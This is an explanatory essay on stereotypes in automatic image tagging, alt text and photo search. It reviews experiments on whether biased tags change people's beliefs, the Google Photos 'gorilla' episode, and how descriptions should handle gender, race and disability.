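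People also gave different reasons for the same association. Some linked women with cats because of the phrase "cat lady", others because they thought women preferred cats to dogs or because some women are called "cougars". Of the reasons people gave for why a stereotype was harmful, 40% were about excluding people, such as looking down on men who cook, and 26% were about pressure to conform, such as the expectation that women make dinner.

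The main test of changed beliefs had 600 participants, half of them women. Each imagined using a photo search on their own phone and saw a page of eight pictures. Five were correct results, and the other three were mistakes. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three versions:

- In the version that reinforced a stereotype, the search was for "oven" and the three mistaken results all showed women.
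- In the version that violated it, the search was also for "oven", but the mistaken results showed men.
- In the neutral version, the search was for "bowl" and the mistaken results showed women.

The neutral page used the same pictures as the reinforcing one. This was possible because the five correct pictures contained both an oven and a bowl, and the three mistaken ones contained neither. Any difference between the groups who saw these two pages therefore had to come from the word in the search box. Other participants saw pages that used a hair dryer and a toothbrush in the same way.

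Participants described the page in a few sentences, then wrote tags and captions for new pictures. After seeing the page again, they answered questions about who uses ovens, who tends to be the homemaker, and how warm and competent women are. They also reported feelings such as respect, pity and envy towards women, and completed a short questionnaire on benevolent sexism, the view that women need men's protection.

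The tagging task tested whether mistakes by software could influence the people who label its future training data. Participants gave the three most relevant tags for a picture that contained both objects. The stereotyped object scored three points if it came first, two if second and one if third. If the mistakes had made the stereotype more salient, people who saw the reinforcing page should have ranked the oven higher in a picture of a woman.

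After adjusting for the number of tests, Wang and colleagues found no significant differences in beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. They suggest that such effects are too gradual and spread out to appear in a short experiment. That may be true, but the same result would occur if the effects didn't exist.

The experiment could also have missed a small immediate effect. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is:

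people needed in each group ≈ 16 / *d*²

Here *d* is the true difference between the groups in standard deviations, and the formula assumes an 80% chance of detecting it. With 200 people in each group, *d* would have to be at least about 0.28 for the study to have that chance, or larger after adjusting for several tests. So the study is evidence against a large immediate effect but not against a small one.

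The results for feelings were much clearer. In one study, 100 people rated how personally harmful they found various errors, on a scale from 0 to 9. In another, which used a larger set of objects, 300 people rated how upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed the errors made them. The table shows how much worse people rated errors that reinforced a stereotype.

| Compared with | Study | Women | Men |
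|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral errors | 100 people | 1.06 | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Neutral errors | 300 people | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Errors that violated a stereotype | 100 people | 0.73 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| Errors that violated a stereotype | 300 people | 0.25 | −0.34 |

Women rated errors that reinforced a stereotype as worse in every comparison, by a quarter of a point to about one point. In the larger study, men were more bothered by errors that violated a stereotype, such as the label "skirt" on a picture of a man.

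Wang and colleagues traced this reversal to things people wear. For wearable objects, such as lipstick and neckties, both women and men rated the violating errors as worse. Judging from the figures, the gap was about 0.2 points for women and nearly a full point for men. For other objects, such as trucks and wine glasses, women rated the reinforcing errors 0.49 points worse, and men saw no real difference.

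The researchers think some men may experience such a label as a threat to their masculinity, or react with hostility to anything that suggests a transgender person. They argue that developers should give less weight to these reactions. This makes it hard to use felt harm as a target when improving a tagger. If a developer minimised total distress, the software might avoid the label "lipstick" for men more carefully than the label "oven" for women. Someone therefore has to judge which distress deserves a remedy, which can't be determined from the ratings.

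It is also uncertain how much distress people really felt. Each participant in these two studies rated several kinds of error, so they could compare the errors and may have guessed what the researchers were interested in. In the smaller study, participants also rated how harmful each error was to society, and those ratings were extremely similar to their ratings of personal harm. Some may have been expressing disapproval of a stereotype instead of reporting their own hurt. The larger study asked about specific feelings, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

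Still, the pattern was consistent enough to take seriously. If bad feelings count as harm, mistaken labels can harm women even when nobody's opinion of women changes. But Katzman and colleagues claim that tags lower a group's standing. That would require changed beliefs or attitudes, which these experiments didn't find.

### Trait words attached to faces

In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025), participants described faces in a way much closer to tagging. They looked at photographs of young white men and women from the Chicago Face Database, which researchers had also used to audit taggers. For each of 24 faces, they chose two words from a list of six to match their first impression of the person's character.

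Participants then judged 24 new faces, this time with two of the six words highlighted as an AI system's recommendations, although the researchers had chosen those words in advance. Some participants saw recommendations that matched gender stereotypes, and others saw ones that reversed them. To measure bias, the researchers used earlier ratings of how strongly people associate each word with men or women.

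Participants chose somewhat stereotypical words even before they saw any recommendations. Stereotypical recommendations increased this bias, and counter-stereotypical ones reversed it. These effects appeared in two experiments, with 203 and 191 people. The same pattern appeared in two further experiments, with 388 people in total, in which short character descriptions by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, replaced the highlighted words.

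Allan and colleagues also calculated the bias in people's choices as a percentage of the bias in the recommendations. For example, if the recommended words for men and women differ by 2.4 points on the five-point scale of gender association, and the words people choose differ by 0.9 points, the percentage is about 37%. In the first experiment, it was about 37% for fully stereotypical recommendations and 21% for fully counter-stereotypical ones. In the second experiment, it was 46% and 29%.

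The researchers conclude that stereotypical recommendations spread more easily than counter-stereotypical ones. But their measure includes the bias people had at the start. Stereotypical recommendations could build on that bias, while counter-stereotypical ones first had to cancel it. The percentages would therefore differ even if both kinds had influenced people equally.

A more basic limitation is that the recommended words stayed on the screen while people made their choices. Participants may have adopted the words because they trusted the system or wanted to finish quickly. The experiment didn't test whether they would later describe a new face differently without recommendations, or whether they had changed their minds about women or men in general. It shows only that a word next to a photograph can influence how people describe the person in it, which is a necessary step towards changing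 their view of a group.

### Why the results seem to conflict

| Experiment | What people saw | What changed | Latest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues | Skewed results for familiar jobs | Estimates of women's share, slightly | Immediately afterwards |
| Vlasceanu and Amodio | Skewed results for unfamiliar jobs | Guesses and hiring choices, greatly | Same session |
| Guilbeault and colleagues | Pictures or news text about jobs | Gender associations, after pictures | Three days later, for implicit bias only |
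| Wang and colleagues | Photo searches with mistakes | Feelings, with no significant change in beliefs | Same session |
| Allan and colleagues | Trait words recommended for faces | Words chosen for those faces | While the words were visible |

Differences in what people could learn from each page may help explain why the results differ. A page of 100 perukers, 90 of them men, seems to be evidence about who makes wigs, while three pictures of women wrongly labelled "oven" are evidence that the software is bad. Wang and colleagues also marked each picture as "In image" or "Not in image", so participants knew which results were wrong and had good reason not to learn anything about women from them.

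The experiments also measured different kinds of belief. Someone can revise their estimate of how many engineers are women, perhaps making it more accurate, without respecting women any less. Warmth, competence and respect are closer to what people mean by a group's standing, and only Wang and colleagues measured these after people saw mistakes. Their null result therefore doesn't contradict the finding that image results affect estimates of women's share of a job.

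Small effects matter in the long run if they accumulate. Suppose each exposure moves someone's estimate 7% of the way towards what the search results show. If nothing wears off, ten exposures would move it 1 − 0.93<sup>10</sup>, or about 52%, of the way. If each effect disappears before the next exposure, the tenth would leave the estimate no closer to the results than the first did. Kay and colleagues cite cultivation theory, which holds that years of television gradually shape viewers' picture of the world, but their experiment tested a single exposure. There is evidence of an effect after three days, but this is only weak evidence about what happens over years.

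People also encounter other evidence in those years, at work, at home and in the news. This could correct a false impression or, if the other evidence is skewed in the same way, strengthen it. Even a long study could not easily separate the effect of tags from other influences unless it randomly assigned people to different taggers.

### The missing experiment on tags

None of these experiments gave people ordinary lists of tags for photographs and then measured their views of a social group. The trait words are the most similar to such tags, but they describe character, which a photograph can't show, and participants chose from them instead of just reading them. In the photo search experiment, people read one label for a whole page of pictures. They also wrote tags, but only so that researchers could see whether the mistakes had influenced them.

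Nearly all the participants could presumably see the pictures too. Blind readers can't check a tag against the picture, so they could rely on it more or be more sceptical of it. *SceneScout* (2025) asked ten blind or low-vision people, all employees of a large US technology company, about their trust in AI descriptions of street scenes, but didn't measure their views of social groups. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) also concerns how reliable the descriptions seem.

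Telling people about bias is different from exposing them to it. In *GLEaN* (2026), participants who learned about bias in AI-generated images became less likely to believe that AI treats groups equally, with their average rating falling from 3.39 to 2.64. Their opinion of AI changed, but this isn't evidence that their opinion of any social group did.

In a better test, blind and sighted volunteers would use a tagging app on their phones for several months. Half of each group, chosen at random, would get tags from a typical tagger that mentions jobs more often for men and looks more often for women. The other half would get equally accurate tags that describe men and women in the same way. The first half would get only what existing products return, so the experiment wouldn't expose anyone to unusually biased tags.

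Researchers would measure participants' estimates of who does which jobs, their respect for different groups and how the tags made them feel. They would do so before the experiment, at the end and again a few months after everyone had stopped using the app, to see whether any change had lasted. A third group could get occasional wrong tags, such as "nurse" for women doctors, to test whether mistakes that participants can't detect have more effect than mistakes they can see.

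The main obstacle is recruiting enough people. If the true effect were a tenth of a standard deviation, a study would need roughly 16/0.1², or 1,600, people in each group. Adjusting for each person's answers at the start would reduce this number. If those answers had a correlation of 0.8 with the later ones, the study would need 1,600 × (1 − 0.8²), or about 580, people in each group. That is still a lot of blind volunteers to recruit, and a smaller study could reliably detect only a larger effect.

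## Alt text and photo search: what to tell readers about people in images

Developers already have to choose words for people in pictures, though no one yet knows how much tags change what readers think. The best choice depends largely on which mistakes readers can detect. A blind woman who hears "nurse" for the doctor in the clinic photograph usually can't tell the tag is wrong. A sighted man who searches an archive for "nurse" can look at the photograph and decide for himself. But if he searches for "doctor" and the photograph doesn't come up, he may never know it exists.

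### Which errors each reader can catch

Microsoft advises high precision for displaying search results, including those in a photo-sharing app, and high recall for indexing or cataloguing a collection. The advice makes sense because people search for different reasons, even though high recall would seem to suit searchers best if they can't see what is missing.

Suppose an archive holds 1,000 photographs, 20 of which show a wheelchair, and someone searches for "wheelchair".

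| Threshold | Photographs returned | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12 | 12 | 100% | 60% |
| Low | 30 | 19 | 63% | 95% |

A high threshold is better for an editor who needs any picture of a wheelchair for an article. But a man looking for the one photograph of his late mother in her wheelchair has a 40% chance of missing it at that threshold, and he would gladly scroll past 11 wrong pictures to find it. A catalogue has to serve both of them. Later searches can't use a correct tag that the catalogue leaves out, whereas a reviewer can still delete a wrong one.

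With alt text, wrong tags do more damage because the reader can't correct them. Suppose a correct tag is worth *b* to the reader and a wrong one does harm *c*. Reading out a tag with confidence *p* is worthwhile if

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, or in other words *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

If a wrong tag is four times as bad as a correct one is good, the threshold should be 4/5, or 0.80. If it is 49 times as bad, the threshold should be 0.98. Facebook has used both thresholds for alt text, though it may not have arrived at them this way. The formula works only if the confidence scores are accurate. The value *b* should also include any harm from leaving out a correct tag, so the threshold should be lower if the omission would mislead the reader.

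### What accessibility guidelines ask for

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard, require a text alternative that serves the same purpose as the image. Screen readers can skip purely decorative images. In *It's Complicated*, Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) summarise the advice on quality by saying that alt text should convey the most important information a viewer would get from the image but not from the surrounding text.

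Under the guidelines, alt text should therefore describe what matters for the image's purpose on the page. On a page about the clinic's step-free entrance, the alt text for the clinic photograph should probably mention the wheelchair. On a page introducing the staff, it should name the doctor. On the website of the company that sold the lamp, it should describe the lamp.

Bennett and colleagues say the guidance doesn't explain when or how to describe people's appearance. Many images also have no description. The share of images with descriptions on large commercial and news websites rose from about 40% in 2006 to 72% in 2018, but only about 0.1% of images on Twitter had one in 2019.

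Readers also want different details depending on where they find an image. Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020) found that blind and low-vision people wanted detailed information about the people in pictures, and that on social networks this included gender, race and physical appearance. *Going Beyond One-Size-Fits-All Image Descriptions* (Stangl, Verma and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up with 28 participants, looked at how the reader's goal and the source of the image together affect what a description should contain. *Accessibility of Profile Pictures* (Mott, Tang and Cutrell, 2023) found mismatches between what sighted people would write about a profile picture and what screen reader users preferred to know.

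### Facebook's automatic alt text

Until 2016, screen readers read out only the sharer's name and the word "photo" for a photo on Facebook. Facebook (2016) then introduced automatic alt text, which might add a description such as "Image may contain three people, smiling, outdoors."

*Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) uses Facebook's research paper and public statements to trace how the company chose the words for its alt text. Thirty annotators reviewed photographs from a random sample and picked three to ten prominent concepts in each. Facebook took the 200 most frequent concepts and removed 103, leaving 97. It took out words for gender, vague adjectives such as "young" and "happy", and concepts that would be hard for a model to learn, such as "landmark". It kept "baby", "beard" and "jewelry".

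So the category list began with human judgements of what is often salient across many photographs, which couldn't show what mattered in a particular one. For a 2017 exhibition, the artist and researcher Lior Zalmanson collected the system's descriptions of famous photographs. The system described a picture of President Kennedy in his car moments before his assassination as "Ten people, car."

Facebook normally displayed a tag only if the model's confidence was at least about 80%, and it required up to 98% for a few sensitive concepts. It tried giving users the confidence for each tag, but they found the numbers cumbersome and hard to interpret, so it settled on the general warning "Image may contain".

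If all four of the clinic tagger's words were on Facebook's list, the 80% threshold would remove "talking", which has a confidence of 0.71, and keep the others. If Facebook treated "wheelchair" as sensitive, it would remove that tag too, because its confidence is only 0.90. A blind reader would then hear "Image may contain clinic, doctor", with no sign that a patient was there.

Facebook's researchers randomly assigned about 9,000 users of VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, to get the system's descriptions or not for two weeks. According to *Automatic Alt-text* (2017), those who got them found photographs easier to interpret and more engaging. Yet the accessibility advocate Chancey Fleet called the feature "famously useless in the blind community". Both could be true, since even three words give more information than "photo" but far less than a sighted user gets from the picture. In July 2019,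 an outage showed many sighted people the alt text in place of Facebook's pictures, and users complained that it was vague.

In January 2021 Facebook announced that it had expanded its alt text to cover 1,200 concepts, and it let users ask for more detail. By then the descriptions could also name people who had agreed to face recognition, but Facebook shut that system down later that year.

### Trust, detail and errors

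Bennett and colleagues interviewed 25 screen reader users about how they wanted descriptions to portray people. Seventeen were people of colour and 11 were non-binary or transgender, including three who were both. The participants therefore had experience of both relying on descriptions and being described wrongly. The lead author found them through activist groups, so they had probably thought about these questions more than most blind people.

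The participants generally didn't trust automatic descriptions, and said they would ask a person if a picture was important. They used the descriptions to read text in images, to decide whether a photograph was worth more effort, or for fun. Several played with Seeing AI, a Microsoft app that guessed people's age and gender. The app sometimes described one participant, who is neither a man nor a woman, as "a 35-year-old woman" and sometimes as "a 50-year-old man". Some found such mistakes funny, while others found them painful.

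Bennett and colleagues also cite evidence that screen reader users may trust automatic descriptions too much. Even people who are generally sceptical can believe a particular description when its error is plausible, such as "nurse" for a doctor in a clinic, because they have no reason to doubt it.

Correcting a mistake later doesn't entirely undo it. One participant pointed out that an automatic description gives a blind person their first impression of a photograph. If a sighted friend contradicts it, the blind person has to compare the two accounts and unlearn the first. Short descriptions can be frustrating even when they are right. Another participant called them a "teaser", with just enough detail to know what was missing.

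Assistants based on general-purpose models now give much longer descriptions of images and answer questions about them. In 2025, for example, Google updated TalkBack, the screen reader on Android phones, so that users could ask its Gemini model about an image. A blind patient could hear a short description of the clinic photograph and then ask whether there was anywhere to sit. This partly solves the problem of guessing what is salient to her, because she can say what she wants to know. But she has to know what to ask, and the clinic tagger's four words would give her no reason to ask about a headscarf.

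Longer descriptions also contain more claims that could be wrong. Suppose an older system gives three tags, each with a 90% chance of being correct, and a newer one gives ten details, each with a 97% chance. If the errors are independent, the older system's description has a 73% chance of being entirely correct (0.90<sup>3</sup>), and the newer one's has a 74% chance (0.97<sup>10</sup>). The newer description is far more informative, but its reader is almost as likely to hear something false. Bennett and colleagues interviewed their participants before these assistants existed, so the participants might trust the assistants more than the older systems, whether or not they should.

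### When blind readers want completeness

Blind readers sometimes need a description of everything in an image, even though alt text is the standard example of describing what is salient. *The Effect of Computer-Generated Descriptions On Photo-Sharing Experiences* is about one group with this need, people with visual impairments who share their own photographs.

The 2017 paper notes that blind and low-vision people have a strong presence on social networks. Before the doctor posts the clinic photograph, she might want to know about anything in it that could cause trouble, such as a patient's record on the laptop screen. Few viewers would mention the screen, but if she doesn't know about it, posting the photograph could seriously breach the patient's privacy.

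Museums have gone further towards completeness than Facebook. Hanley and colleagues compared Facebook's rules with those of two museums, the Cooper Hewitt design museum in New York and the Museum of Contemporary Art in Chicago. Cooper Hewitt's general rule is that blind visitors should have access to whatever sighted visitors can see. It provides a short description by default and a longer one for anyone who wants it. This is easier for museums because they have fewer images to describe. The Chicago museum's collection has about 2,500 pieces, while Facebook's users upload about 350 million images a day.

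Some participants in Bennett and colleagues' study wanted descriptions to tell them who appears in films, news and advertising. To do that, a description has to cover the same details for everyone. If it mentions race only for people who aren't white, a reader can't tell whether the others are white or the writer left out their race.

Several participants nevertheless objected to including appearance in every description. A sighted person may barely notice someone's race in a photograph, but a listener can't avoid hearing it when the description mentions it. One way to reconcile these wishes is to give a short, selective description first and the details on request, as Cooper Hewitt does.

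### From stored tags to vectors

Older photo search programs store tags for each picture and check them for the words the user types. A search for "wheelchair" finds the clinic photograph, but a search for "headscarf" doesn't, because the tagger never produced that word.

Newer systems compare the query's embedding, also called a vector, with those of the photographs. If the program scales every vector to a length of 1, it can measure how well a query matches a photograph by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding up the results. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation:

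| | Vector | Match with "headscarf" |
|---|---|---|
| Query: "headscarf" | (0.6, 0.8) | |
| Clinic photograph | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 |
| Beach photograph | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.0 = 0.60 |

The clinic photograph comes first, although nobody ever tagged it "headscarf".

This method ranks every photograph, however bad the match. Microsoft warns that its own version always returns something, so a search for "dogs playing in the backyard" in a collection of only people may return pictures of people. A developer can set a minimum score to prevent this, but some correct photographs may then be excluded. In *Why Google Photos search feels broken* (2026), a WTOP columnist blames such a threshold when people can't find pictures they know they have, though this explanation doesn't come from Google.

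Vectors can also reproduce stereotypes without tags. Microsoft cautions that its model associates names with stereotypical genders and ethnicities. A search for "Fatima" might therefore return the doctor in the headscarf, even if that isn't her name.

In 2024, Google Photos began to accept descriptions in everyday language and introduced Ask Photos, which uses Gemini to answer questions such as what the user ate on a trip. Google said that year that nearly half a billion people a month searched their photographs with Google Photos. After complaints that simple searches were slow and returned too few photographs, Google added its older search method to Ask Photos in 2025. In March 2026 it introduced a button for switching between Ask Photos and the older search, as Tom's Guide's *Google caves, lets people search Google Photos without AI* (2026) reported.

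### Google Photos and the word "gorilla"

In 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software engineer, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend "gorillas". Google apologised and said it would stop applying the label to groups of photographs. It also promised longer-term work on which words to use for people and on recognising darker-skinned faces. PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) reports that Google blamed a lack of photographs of Black people in its training data.

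More than two years later, The Star's *Google fixed ‘racist algorithm’ by blocking gorillas from image recognition* (2018) reported that the remedy was to block the word "gorilla". In May 2023 the New York Times tested the app with 44 images of people, animals and objects. According to PetaPixel's summary, searches for cats and kangaroos worked, but searches for gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans and monkeys found nothing, although some of the images showed primates. Apple's photo app also failed to find most primates. It returned results for "gorilla" only when the word appeared in the picture, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape.

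A Google spokesman told the newspaper that the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm". The threshold formula gives this view some support. If tagging a person "gorilla" is 10,000 times as bad as a correct "gorilla" tag is useful, the model would need a confidence above 0.9999 before using the word, which is close to a ban in practice. The block spares people a label with a long racist history, though it also removes one way for users to find their zoo photographs.

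But blocking a word doesn't remove the association from the model. In *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, Kayser-Bril describes two versions of a cartoon that differed in the characters' skin tone. Apple's software labelled only the darker-skinned characters "Animal", and Google's image service labelled only that version "Mammal". In most of the other cartoons he tried with Google's service, darkening a character's skin was enough to produce an animal label. A Google director called the result "unacceptable". These few cartoons show that a similar mistake can return under a word nobody thought to block, but not how often this happens with photographs of real people.

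The latest reports don't say whether Google Photos still blocks the word "gorilla". *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (Shah, 2026) mentions complaints that Ask Photos struggles to find a monkey at the zoo, which could be due to a block or to poor search. In August, Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) relayed a user's complaint that searches for "weed" and "cannabis" returned nothing, even with the older search method, so Google Photos apparently still blocks some words.

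The same user found the cannabis pictures by typing "hemp". In vector search, photographs hidden by blocking one word can still be found with another, because words with similar meanings have similar vectors. Vector search could also repeat the 2015 problem in a new way. If a library has no pictures of gorillas and the program must return something, a search for "gorilla" could bring up photographs of Black people, even though no stored tag connects them with the word. A developer who removes the block therefore needs to test searches for things that aren't in the library.

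### Whether to name gender, race and disability

In 2020 Google stopped returning "man" and "woman" from its image service and began returning labels such as "person", because appearance doesn't reveal someone's gender. Microsoft lets its customers choose between "a man and a woman sitting on a bench" and "two people sitting on a bench". Hanley and colleagues found that organisations that write alt text also had quite different rules:

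| | Facebook | Cooper Hewitt | Museum of Contemporary Art |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Never | If clearly performed or verifiable | If clearly evident and verifiable |
| Race and skin tone | Race only with very high confidence, according to press reports | Skin tone if clearly visible, ethnicity if known | Skin tone if clearly visible, race if obvious and known |
| Disability | No published rule | Physical disabilities, though its examples mention only a wheelchair | No published rule |

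The first reason to leave out these words is that they can harm the people in the pictures. Of the 11 non-binary and transgender people whom Bennett and colleagues interviewed, nine said that others' wrong assumptions about them had done them significant harm, compared with four of the 17 people of colour. One interviewee had put a lot of work into teaching others to write image descriptions, but people then used the descriptions to misgender them.

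Higher confidence thresholds don't solve this problem. Hanley and colleagues distinguish three questions that developers tend to treat as one: whether the model is accurate, whether a picture can show the characteristic at all, and whether the characteristic matters in this context. A confidence score is relevant only to the first. A model could wrongly label the third person in the clinic photograph a man and assign that label 99% confidence, because the people who labelled its training data would have made the same judgment.

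"Wheelchair" is easier to justify than "man", since a wheelchair is plainly visible, but the word can still fail the third test. Sina Bahram, an accessibility consultant who advised both museums, said that a wheelchair may be critical in one picture and of no interest in another. He also warned that avoiding the subject because it is difficult would be "implicit censorship".

Sighted people notice cues to race, gender and disability all the time, and the argument for describing these cues is that blind people are entitled to comparable information. Nineteen of Bennett and colleagues' participants considered this information extremely important when identity was the topic of conversation. One of them, a Black man who is deafblind, got into an argument online with an activist who accused him of talking to her in a typically male way. He hadn't known she was a woman. Another participant learned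 only from a passing remark that a colleague was Black, and regretted that they hadn't talked earlier about their experiences as women of colour.

Some participants believed that people assume someone is white, cisgender (not transgender) and non-disabled unless told otherwise. If they are right, describing someone only as a "person" can also give readers a false picture, even though the description is accurate.

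When the writer can't ask the person in the image, 24 of the 25 participants preferred a compromise in which the description gives visible details, such as skin tone, clothing, hairstyle or a white cane, but leaves out the identity a viewer might infer from them. Hanley and colleagues see two advantages in this. Readers can draw their own conclusions, as sighted people do, and they do so privately, whereas a platform's label may be visible to everyone, including the person it misdescribes.

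The compromise has limits. If the alt text says only "person, red nail polish", the reader will probably treat the nail polish as a sign of gender, because the description gives no other clue. "Medium skin tone" may mean little to someone who has never seen colour. A few non-binary and transgender participants wanted descriptions to state their gender correctly, because that would affirm it. Two participants thought that if sighted writers make assumptions about identity, they should share those assumptions with readers.

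Another option is to name the people in an image, which would let friends draw on what they already know. Names work less well for strangers, and using them may pressure people into accepting face recognition to avoid a worse description.

### Misnaming and erasure

Removing tags can prevent a group's members from being mislabeled, but it can also make the group impossible to find. Suppose a hospital has portraits of 1,000 employees, of whom 500 are women, 490 are men and 10 are non-binary. A tagger labels everyone "man" or "woman" and is right about 98% of the men and women. It mislabels about 20 of them and all 10 non-binary employees, so about a third of its errors affect 1% of the staff.

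If the hospital deletes both tags, it removes all 30 errors but also the 490 correct "woman" tags, so a search that relies on them can no longer find any of the hospital's women. Adding a "non-binary" tag wouldn't remove all the errors while keeping the correct tags, because the tagger would have to guess from appearance who should get it.

Katzman and colleagues suggest that the right balance between mislabelling people and erasing them depends on what the tags are used for. A social media company might delete tags to avoid demeaning anyone, while the developers of a tool for blind people might decide that erasing a group is worse than sometimes mislabelling its members. Bennett and colleagues' participants didn't all agree that erasure was worse. When they weighed better access against the risk of bias, six still wanted companies to release automatic descriptions of people's appearance,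 nine wanted them to wait for improvements, and ten doubted that such descriptions were appropriate.

For the clinic photograph, the choice might be among three descriptions:

| Alt text | What it gets right | What it gets wrong or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Three people talking in a clinic | Misnames nobody | Omits the doctor's role, her headscarf and the wheelchair |
| A Muslim woman doctor talking with a disabled man and another man | Makes it clear that the doctor is a woman | Guesses her religion and misgenders the third person |
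| A doctor in a headscarf talking with someone in a wheelchair and a third person | Gives visible details and misnames nobody | Leaves out gender, and makes the headscarf and wheelchair stand out |

The third version is probably the best that software can do with a stranger's photograph. It would be fairer if it also mentioned what the others were wearing, so that the headscarf didn't seem to be the only clothing worth noticing.

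The clinic itself can do better because it can ask the people in the photograph how they want to be described. If the photograph is on a page for patients who would prefer to see a woman, the doctor's gender is the most useful fact in it, and she can confirm it. The third person can choose "non-binary", "person" or just a name. The man can say whether he minds having his wheelchair mentioned. Participants in the interviews always preferred the words they used for themselves, and they thought it acceptable to take someone's gender from a social media profile. Even then, people who are open about their gender only with friends would need control over who gets which description.

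Photo search allows a different compromise, because the program can use words that it never displays. The archive could keep "woman" in its index, so that a search for "woman doctor" finds the photograph, but show no gender tag beside it. The third person would then never see the word "man" under their picture, though the photograph would still come up when someone searched for men. In a vector search, it might come up even if the archive deleted the tag, since the embedding may still reflect hair, clothes and other features that the model associates with men. Microsoft's gender-neutral setting has a similar limitation, because the customer chooses how the service describes people and the third person in the clinic photograph has no say in that choice.
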